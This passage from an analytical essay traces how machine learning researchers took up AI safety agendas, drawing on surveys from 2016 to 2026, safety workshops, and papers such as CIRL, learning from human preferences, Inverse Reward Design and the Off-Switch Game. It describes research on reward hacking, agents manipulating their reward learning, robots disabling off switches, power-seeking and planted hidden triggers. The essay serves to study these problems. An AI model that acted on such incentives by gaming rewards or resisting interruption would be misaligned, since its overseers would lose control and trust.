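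Several features of the new definition would make it easier to support. It did not mention existential risk, which some researchers regarded as science fiction, and it used the word "trustworthy", which few people would oppose. It also no longer excluded work whose main aim is better performance. A classifier that copes with unfamiliar pictures is both safer and better at its job, so a researcher who had spent years on that problem could now count it as safety research and ask for more of it. The 2016 question was about what "society" should prioritise, whereas the 2019 question named the tech industry, academia and governments.

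The new definition was, however, closer to the agendas. Distributional shift is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and a misspecified objective produces behaviour that departs from the operator's true intentions. The 2019 figure is therefore better evidence than the 2016 one that researchers favoured the kind of work Amodei and colleagues had proposed. It is worse evidence of their views on systems far more capable than those of the day, which neither the new definition nor its examples mentioned.

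Zhang and colleagues describe the result as significant growth in support, but acknowledge that the change in definitions may have caused it. The group surveyed had also changed. Many of the 2018 authors had not published at these conferences in 2015, so some of the growth may have come from newcomers who already held these views rather than from researchers changing their minds.

In late 2019, the same 284 people rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4. Only eight (3%) chose 0, for which the survey's example was hearing of the concept for the first time. The example for 4 was having worked on the topic, and 42 people (15%) chose it. The most common answer was 2. People rated themselves after reading the broad definition, so someone who had published on adversarial inputs could truthfully choose 4 without ever having read a safety agenda.

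### Value alignment beside other issues

Another part of the 2019 survey asked about safety alongside other concerns. Each respondent rated five issues from a list of 13 on how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

| Issue | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency in criminal justice | 2.59 |
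| Safe autonomous vehicles | 2.58 |
| Critical AI system failures | 2.57 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 |
| Accurate medical diagnosis | 2.45 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 |
| Fairness and transparency in hiring | 2.18 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 |

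Value alignment came tenth, but it scored only about a quarter of a point below the top of the list, and researchers still rated it between "somewhat" and "very" important. The gap between value alignment and critical failures, at least, is too large to be chance. The American public, who had rated the same issues in 2018, gave value alignment a higher score (2.55) than the researchers did.

The wording makes this result less damaging to the agendas than it looks. The item described the issue as making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Two of the top three issues were accidents: unsafe autonomous vehicles, and failures such as a regional power cut lasting several days or a market crash caused by algorithms. Researchers who put these near the top and "human values" near the bottom cared about harm from badly designed systems, but they seem to have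 cared more about named failures than about a general aim that could mean almost anything. The ten-year limit would also have lowered the rating from anyone who associated alignment with machines that were still decades away.

Researchers with first degrees from Asia rated this item 2.51 on average, and those from North America 2.18, but these averages come from only 55 and 36 people.

### The old wording again in 2022 and 2023

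Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, with mostly identical questions. For the 2023 round, which was far larger, they invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those they reached. Where they checked, NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the rest.

Of the 1,329 people who answered the question on priorities, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Half of the respondents read the 2016 definition unchanged, including its mention of existential risks, which suggests that a result near 70% doesn't require a softer definition. The others read the same text with an added example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference. However, this change was much smaller than the one in 2019, so the comparison doesn't show that definitions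 never matter.

The timing of the increase matters more for the period from 2015 to 2019. Under the old wording, support had already risen from just under half to nearly 70% in the six years before ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found only a slight rise after 2022, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys.

Nobody asked the old question in 2019, so the effect of the new definition in that year is uncertain. If support rose steadily from 2016 to 2022, the old wording would have produced about 59% in autumn 2019. The new definition and the other changes would then account for roughly nine of the 21 points, and a real shift in opinion for the other twelve. The definition would explain almost none of the increase if most of the shift came early, and almost all of it if the shift came after 2019. A moderate real increase by 2019 is most likely, but the full 21 points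 should not be read as a change in opinion.

Opinions about Russell's problem moved too, and here the comparison is cleaner because the questions stayed the same:

| Respondents who thought the problem was | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Harder, or much harder, than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |

Despite this, respondents in 2023 did not generally think that working on the problem was more valuable than working on others. The odd combination of answers from 2016 had persisted even though the field had changed enormously. This counts somewhat against the idea that researchers held back only because advanced AI was far away, since the combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2061 to 2047 (although 24 years may still have seemed a long time). Difficulty could explain only part of the reluctance in 2016, but it may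 have become a better explanation by 2023, since a majority now considered the problem unusually hard.

The 2023 questions also separate two parts of Russell's argument that the earlier survey had combined. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely some of the most advanced systems of 2043 were to have each one. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", which is the behaviour that misspecified objectives lead to. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the typical answer was below an even chance. Researchers thought systems were much more likely to exploit loopholes than to seek power, although Russell derives both from the same premises.

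Respondents gave a higher probability of disaster when the question mentioned a loss of control. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A similar gap had appeared in 2022. Describing a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

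Despite respondents' sympathy for safety research, about 55% of the 671 people who answered a question about public concern thought that people's worries about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Familiarity and concern

Many researchers may have doubted the risks because they had never encountered the arguments, in which case the agendas failed mainly as communication. Field (2025) proposes a similar explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the usual name for the third step of Russell's argument, about self-preservation and resources.

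About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates their familiarity with it.) The alignment problem was better known, and 47% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

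This last relationship is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also come largely from one small group. Field had invited safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, and judging from the published percentages, about eight of them said what they worked on. They knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. If they knew the term well and everyone else knew it only slightly, these eight could produce a correlation of about that size on their own.

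The larger surveys provide only modest support. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI safety wanted slightly more priority for it, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. In 2023, the median probability of extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that this may work in reverse, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. (A table in their paper implies a far larger gap on a related question. It has 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but the next table puts that group's median at 5%, so at least one of the two must be wrong.)

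Field also ran an experiment that tests the idea more directly. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. One text was an excerpt from Russell's "Of myths and moonshine", the source of the argument in the 2016 survey. Readers found it the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts changed opinions by more than chance could explain. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it doesn't support the hope that sceptical researchers would change their minds after reading a good short statement of the case.

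Some of Field's respondents accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term well. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew the term well or fairly well. Field also found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve artificial general intelligence, or they may have been agreeing with whatever sounded reasonable.

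By 2026, surveys had shifted to whether AI development should continue at its current speed. In a November 2026 news article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% had preferred faster progress. The two figures are not good evidence of a trend, because the 2023 question was about optimism, applied to all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer. A researcher could also want a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with misspecified objectives, and one who wanted more safety research in 2019 might have opposed any slowdown.

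## Safety and reliability workshops at major conferences

Between June 2016 and August 2019, the three leading machine learning conferences and two that cover all of AI, AAAI and IJCAI, hosted at least seven workshops on reliable, aligned or safe AI. A workshop takes more effort and commitment than a survey answer, because someone has to propose and organise it, the conference has to accept it, and other researchers have to write papers for it or at least spend a day attending. Italics in the table mark topics about a system's objectives, human control over it, or AI far more advanced than what existed at the time.

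| Workshop | Date and place | Organisers | Topics in the call for papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2016 | 23 June, New York | Six, from Stanford, Oregon State, Cambridge and MIRI | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS 2016 | 9 December, Barcelona | Five, from Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, *value learning*, monitoring |
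| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2017 | 11 August, Sydney | Four, all but one from the NIPS 2016 team | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, *value alignment*, *reward hacking*, human factors |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | 9 December, Long Beach | Five, three of them from the NIPS 2016 team | *Learning complex rewards*, reliable engineering, *incomplete instructions and fallible users* |
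| SafeAI, AAAI 2019 | 27 January, Honolulu | Five, from three European universities, a French research agency and Lockheed Martin | 18 topics, including *side effects*, *reward hacking*, *corrigibility*, *scalable oversight* and *general AI* |
| SafeML, ICLR 2019 | 6 May, New Orleans | Eight, four of them from DeepMind | 11 topics, including *reward hacking*, *side effects*, *interruptibility*, fairness and privacy |
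| AISafety, IJCAI 2019 | 11–12 August, Macao | Eight, including four from SafeAI | 18 topics, nearly the same as SafeAI's |

In these calls, robustness means a system can handle unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, awareness means it can detect when its predictions have become unreliable, and monitoring means people can check on it.

### How the calls changed

Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", sent out the first call for papers in April 2016, about two months before that paper appeared. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, asked how anyone could be confident that a system with a good record would keep performing well on new or hostile inputs. He gave autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as the reasons to care. He mentioned objectives in only one clause, about how a system should act in a radically new situation when it is uncertain about its loss function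 (the formula that scores its errors). Of the workshop calls, this one had the least about the long-term agendas, although its organisers had the closest ties to them. Two of the six worked at MIRI, and a third, Tom Dietterich, had co-written the AI Magazine version of the 2015 open letter.

Those three organisers had left by the NIPS workshop that December. The new organisers included Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, who worked with Russell on machines that learn what people want. Steinhardt's second call for papers (2016) added value learning, which covered how a system could learn a value function that balances everything relevant and how it should act while unsure of that function. In the call for papers for ICML 2017, Weller (2017) called this topic value alignment and added reward hacking, with a link to an example from OpenAI. The second sentence of the call still mentioned self-driving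 cars and surgical assistants.

*Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, the call for the NIPS 2017 workshop by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, began with the need for an autonomous agent to share the objectives of the people it affects. It compared misaligned machines to employees and other human agents with bad incentives. The call listed reliability, including robustness to distributional shift and hostile data, as one of three "central challenges in value alignment". Much of the research was the same as a year earlier, when value learning had been one topic within reliability.

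The 2019 calls were broader, so objectives and advanced AI took up a smaller share of their topics: three of 11 at ICLR, and five or six of 18 at AAAI and IJCAI. They were also more explicit about future AI. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* said that systems might find "more clever ways to optimize for a misspecified objective" as they became more advanced. The IJCAI call, EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, included systems "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence". Both that call and EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* name four of the five problems from "Concrete Problems", all but safe exploration. By then organisers from a French research agency and an arms manufacturer were using the agenda's vocabulary, which is good evidence that it had spread beyond the people who wrote the agenda.

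Researchers who read only the 2016 and 2017 conference programmes would have seen fewer of the workshops' safety topics. The programme entry for the NIPS 2016 workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists four topics and omits value learning, which the emailed call had included. The ICML 2017 entry likewise omits value alignment and reward hacking, which were in its emailed call. The organisers may have put forward the less contentious topics because they needed a committee's approval, or they may have written the programme text first and thought of more topics later. Weller's email supports the second explanation, since it opens with the programme text, which mentions three topics, and then lists seven.

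Some readers picked out what they wanted from the longer version anyway. Sébastien Destercke, a French computer scientist, forwarded Weller's email to a mailing list for imprecise probability researchers and recommended "in particular the robustness aspects".

An organiser who agreed with Amodei and colleagues that the same research would help with near and distant risks had no reason to lead with the distant ones, so it would be unfair to treat the cars and surgical robots as a disguise. But the wording of the calls limits what the early workshops can show. A researcher who submitted a paper on reliable image classifiers in 2016 was answering a call about reliable classifiers and may have had no opinion about misspecified objectives.

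### The NIPS 2016 workshop

The sponsors of the Barcelona workshop were CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (also based in Cambridge), and the Open Philanthropy Project (a foundation that funded work on AI risk). CSER describes the result as "29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and says such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

The day's schedule looks like that of a meeting on software quality. The NIPS (2016) workshop book lists 12 talks, not counting the opening remarks, poster previews and closing discussion. Their subjects included rules for building reliable systems, a scoring sheet for testing them before release, a debugging tool, causal inference, and the software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system). Judging by the titles, only Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives"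 was mainly about objectives.

The posters had more of the longer-term work. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out three papers from the workshop as relevant to long-term safety:

- Armstrong and Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to earn as much reward as possible. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate the learning, since it can do better by ending up with a reward that is easy to earn.
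- Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell examined a robot with an off switch, and found that rewarding it for being compliant can have bad effects of its own.
- Lipton and colleagues looked at agents that learn to avoid a disaster and then forget. As the agent improves, it meets the disaster less often, loses the memory of it, and eventually repeats the mistake. Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a second model that estimates how likely each situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

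The first two papers are close to Russell's argument, while the third is about safe exploration and would interest anyone who trains robots. None of them had a full talk. Krakovna listed only highlights, so there may have been others, but even twice as many would be only about a fifth of the 29.

CSER's description is therefore accurate only under a broad definition of safety. Many of the other papers probably count as safety research by the standard of "Concrete Problems", which included distributional shift, but few would by the standard of MIRI's agendas. The mix of topics still helped the organisers, because an engineer who came to hear about testing software would also have seen a poster on off switches. A workshop devoted to misaligned superintelligence would have attracted mostly people already interested in the subject.

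### Papers at the 2019 workshops

The fullest account of what researchers submitted comes from SafeML, where Krakovna was one of the organisers. According to Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, the 35 accepted papers divided up as follows:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
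| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

The workshop aimed partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers gave equal time to specification (their heading for problems with objectives), robustness and assurance, with one invited and one contributed talk on each. The submissions were much less balanced. Half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples, which Krakovna gives as the reason the accepted papers were skewed. Submissions show what people were already working on rather than what organisers hoped for, and in early 2019 relatively few of them were working on objectives.

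Some of the five long-term papers directly tested the problem described in the agendas. Ryan Carey altered three standard environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. He then tried a "quantilizing" agent, which chooses at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best, a form of the mild optimisation that MIRI had wanted researchers to study. In all three environments it earned more of the true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated examples. David Krueger and colleagues showed that a system can have an incentive to change its surroundings to make its task easier. For instance, a household robot predicting whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is easier to guess. Another of the five, by Clark and Hadfield, proposed private regulators under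 government supervision. It involved no machine learning, so counting it among the five is generous.

It is debatable whether the 14 papers on adversarial examples should also count as a response to the agendas. Panellists at SafeML pointed out that a system which games its reward has, in effect, found an adversarial example for the reward function. They also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for value alignment. Goodfellow, who did much to establish the subject, urged researchers there to look beyond tiny changes to an input. Most adversarial work deals with faults caused by an attacker, whereas "Concrete Problems" was about accidents. The best paper at SafeAI also dealt with an attacker. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the award went to an IBM team for a way of detecting hidden triggers planted in a neural network.

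Alignment had a larger share of the workshop papers at the two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists 22 contributions, and about six have titles concerned with side effects, interruption, alignment or artificial general intelligence. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists 21, of which seven or eight have such titles. Two of the IJCAI papers proposed ways to stop an agent from causing needless side effects, the first problem in "Concrete Problems". Most of the other papers at the two workshops dealt with self-driving cars, attacks, privacy and engineering standards. Titles are a rough guide, and Krakovna knew more about the contents of the SafeML papers when she classified them, so the difference from her five in 35 may be smaller than it looks.

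ICML 2019 had a tutorial on the subject, *Safe Machine Learning*. A tutorial is in some ways better evidence than a workshop, because it is a long introductory lecture for the whole conference and needs a body of results worth teaching. *Safe Machine Learning* used the same three headings as SafeML. Its abstract described a particular focus on specification, but defined specification to include both reinforcement learning agents with the wrong reward and models that pick up historical prejudice from their data. Fairness was a large and growing subject by 2019, and could have drawn an audience to the tutorial on its own.

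### What a place on the programme shows

A workshop's acceptance shows that a few committee members expected an audience for it, though most of the conference could still have thought the subject misguided. In its call for proposals, NIPS (2017) described workshops as "an informal forum", encouraged controversial issues and open problems, and asked for topics relevant to "an appreciable fraction" of the community. ICML asked for "emerging and futuristic research topics" in its 2017 call. IJCAI considered the quality of the proposal, the organisers' experience, past attendance, and how distinct each topic was from the others. Under rules like these, an unusual subject had a good chance if competent people proposed it.

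ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists 23 workshops, the NIPS 2016 book lists 50, and the ICML (2017) programme lists 22. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild appeared once at each conference, making up three of the 95 workshops. Interpretability, which many people counted as a branch of safety, also had one workshop at each conference, as did computational biology. Music discovery had one at ICML in both 2016 and 2017. By this measure, reliability had become an ordinary specialist interest by 2017. Its place on the programme does not show that machine learning researchers in general considered it urgent, any more than music discovery's does.

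Attendance figures are scarce. Krakovna estimates that around 100 people came to SafeML, which she considered a pretty good turnout. The organisers of a 2017 ICML workshop on autonomous vehicles expected at least 200, and almost 6,000 people attended NIPS in 2016. Some of those at SafeML would have come for adversarial examples or privacy.

The workshops also had lenient submission rules. For ICML 2017, Weller asked for papers of no more than four pages, and reviewers could see who had written them. SafeML published no formal proceedings and let authors submit the same work elsewhere. These rules let a doctoral student try out the subject with little commitment, and some of the papers may have been such trials. The SafeAI and AISafety papers, however, appeared in published proceedings after two or three people had reviewed each one.

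A more basic limitation is that workshops provide evidence only of interest. Researchers who thought value alignment was nonsense could attend another session, leaving no record of their opinion. The 2016 survey at least let sceptics record their view, but workshops could not show how many sceptics there were or whether their share was shrinking.

There were also fewer people behind the meetings than the list suggests. Eleven people filled the 20 organising places at the four workshops of 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt was involved in all four, and Weller and Hadfield-Menell in three each. Across all seven workshops, 27 people filled 41 places. The speakers overlapped too, and Goodfellow gave talks at four of the seven. A few energetic organisers can keep a series going for years even if the field around them changes little.

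Weller was the only organiser of the three 2019 workshops who had also organised an earlier one, and the new teams included people from industry and from universities in Asia and continental Europe. Reliability was also becoming a subject of its own. In 2019, ICML hosted a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, whose stated motivation was again self-driving cars and medicine. David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher, already had the impression at NIPS 2017 that safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community".

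## Safety papers in peer review

Unlike people at a safety workshop, main-track reviewers may have no interest in safety. Between 2016 and 2019, main tracks accepted at least seven papers about learning the right objective or keeping a system interruptible. NIPS accepted three, while ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and UAI (the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a smaller and more theoretical meeting) accepted one each. NIPS published the reviews of papers it accepted, so anyone can read what its reviewers liked and disliked about its three.

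### Teaching a robot what to value

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the paper closest to Russell's argument, and Russell is one of its four authors. It begins with King Midas and a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give a robot the right objective. In IRL, a program watches someone act and infers what reward that person seems to be pursuing. The first flaw is that a robot that adopted the reward of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot always aim at the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible,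 but an efficient demonstration can teach poorly. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, and a quantity θ determines how much each outcome is worth. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The human therefore gains by teaching the robot about θ, and the robot gains by learning, although the rules include neither aim.

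In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot uses IRL, so it assumes that whatever the human makes is the best choice at that moment.

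| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the human makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess becomes 0.25, which makes 90 staples look much better than 50 staples and 50 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human values the two equally. The human loses 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.10 from what the robot does next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would act alone is not, in general, the best way to teach, even when the robot expects exactly that. They also tested this in a simulated navigation task. An expert's path led to the best spot on a grid, and the robot learned little else from it, whereas an instructive path passed both good spots.

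The paper also shows that the problem reduces to one for a single decision-maker, because θ is the only private information. When two cooperating players each have private information, finding their best joint strategy is usually extremely hard, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. In the reduced problem, the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ, so 100 world states and ten values give 1,000 hidden states. To act optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state and its own belief about θ.

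None of the four reviews on NIPS's page for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions AI risk or value alignment, although the paper is presented as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. The closest any comes is a request to explain the King Midas analogy, "since not all readers might be familiar". The reviewers judged the work as a model of robots learning from people. One liked the "general unifying framework", and two others called the model or the work novel. They were less impressed by the mathematics. One found the theoretical results "quite straightforward", another thought they were not particularly deep, and a third considered one proof "either wrong or not clear enough" and doubted the whole contribution. A reviewer also wanted experiments with real data.

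One reviewer asked whether the result held only because the human and the robot could do different things. In the office supplies example, it did. If the human could also choose between making 50 of each and 90 of one kind, someone with θ = 0.49 would make 50 of each even when acting alone, and the robot would be right to copy that. In the navigation task, though, the expert's path is a poor lesson for a different reason, as it never visits the second-best spot.

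The complaint about practicality lasted longer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger versions of the game, such as one in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. The cooperative solution earned more reward there than standard IRL. But the paper's discussion section describes the work as "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

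### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a method that worked on much larger problems. The six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had co-written "Concrete Problems". The method deals with what that agenda called scalable oversight. A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a reward for it or demonstrate it, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can score all of that by hand. Christiano and colleagues had a second program learn to predict the person's judgements and supply the scores instead. Three processes run at the same time:

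1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system selects pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

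To connect rewards with choices, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip, giving totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, and assumes that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing clip 2, training lowers *R*₁ relative to *R*₂ until the predictions fit. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. They trained several predictors and mostly asked about pairs on which the predictors disagreed.

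| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, better than the true reward on one, poor on another |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Driving level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | about 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

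The backflip is the most persuasive result, because nobody had an obvious way to write a reward for it. Teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues reported in the preprint's abstract that people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience, and in the conference version they put the figure at about 0.1%.

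The evidence in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is weak in places because each result with real human feedback on the robotics and Atari tasks came from a single training run, and its authors supplied the feedback themselves for two of the robotics tasks and all the new behaviours. Human feedback also never got the agent past the first level of the Atari game *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

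A learned reward can be misspecified just like a written one. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, because people could mark down the strange behaviour once it appeared.

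*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) cites Nick Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems" in its introduction on misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems. None of the three reviewers on NIPS's review page discussed this concern. The most favourable reviewer praised an "important problem" and well-conducted experiments, and predicted "a lot of attention from the community". Another called the method a trivial extension of earlier work. The third found it "rather incremental" and was less enthusiastic if the main advance was just using a neural network on harder tasks.

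Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as scaling up an existing approach, using simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in the closest earlier experiments. The third reviewer also distrusted a result that looked too good. Agents sometimes learned better from simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with more true reward, than from the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the predictor makes learning easier by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The reviewer wanted a more rigorous analysis.

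The prediction that the paper would attract attention proved right. In March 2026, Paper Digest ranked it 15th in its list *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper*. Developers of language models had replaced the video clips with pairs of written answers, and the technique, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT. That success is weak evidence that researchers accepted the safety motive, since a company that only wanted a more helpful product would also have had reason to use the technique.

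### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) kept the written reward but changed how the robot interprets it. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may produce bad behaviour in others. A reward written for clean roads, for example, may lead a car to drive too fast on snow. The paper proposed that a robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designers want, and infer which true rewards could have led them to write it.

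The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Write *w* for the true reward and *v* for the written one. The method assumes that designers are likely to write a *v* that produces good behaviour, by the standard of *w*, in the environment they had in mind:

P(*v* given *w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that *v* produces there).

The constant β measures how competent the designers are. Multiplying by a prior probability for each *w* and normalising gives the probability of each true reward, given what the designers wrote.

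Suppose a robot trains on a map of grass and dirt and later meets lava, which its designers never considered. The robot loses one point for every step, and the written reward adds nothing for lava. Because there was no lava in training, the designers would have written the same reward whether the true value of lava was −10, 0 or +10, so the written reward doesn't show which is correct. The robot must now choose between a five-step route that crosses one square of lava and an eight-step route that avoids it.

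| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth 0 | If lava is worth +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, across lava | −15 | −5 | +5 |
| Eight steps, around it | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the middle column and crosses. A robot that treats the three columns as equally likely and averages them also crosses, because the average for crossing is the same −5. The robot goes round only if it is also averse to risk, for example if it chooses the route with the better worst case. The safety therefore comes from combining uncertainty with caution, but such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that happen to be good. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors tested this kind of risk-averse planning on small artificial maps and found that it could reduce both side effects and reward hacking.

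NIPS's review page for *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) shows that all three reviewers addressed the paper's safety motivation. One thought the paper offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem" and recommended acceptance. Another called unintended consequences of reward functions "a highly relevant topic for the NIPS audience". The third thought the problem had real-world relevance but complained that the paper lacked a clear definition of reward hacking.

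The reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* criticized its exposition and evidence. One, who considered the topic highly relevant, suspected "substantial confusion" in how the paper applied Bayes' rule, the core of its method, and raised the score after the authors explained it. Another, who recommended acceptance, would have liked an experiment on a real problem with a person supplying the reward. NIPS nevertheless gave the paper an oral presentation, which it offered to only a small fraction of accepted papers. The difference from the 2016 reviews may reflect the subject more than any change in the field, because a reviewer could hardly discuss this paper without discussing misspecified rewards.

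### Off switches and interruptions

Two other papers took up Russell's argument about systems that resist interruption. In one of them, *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) examined when a robot would have an incentive not to disable its off switch. IJCAI published the paper in its main track.

The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows *U* and decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because the human stops every harmful action and permits every good one. In that case, waiting is never worth less than acting at once or switching off.

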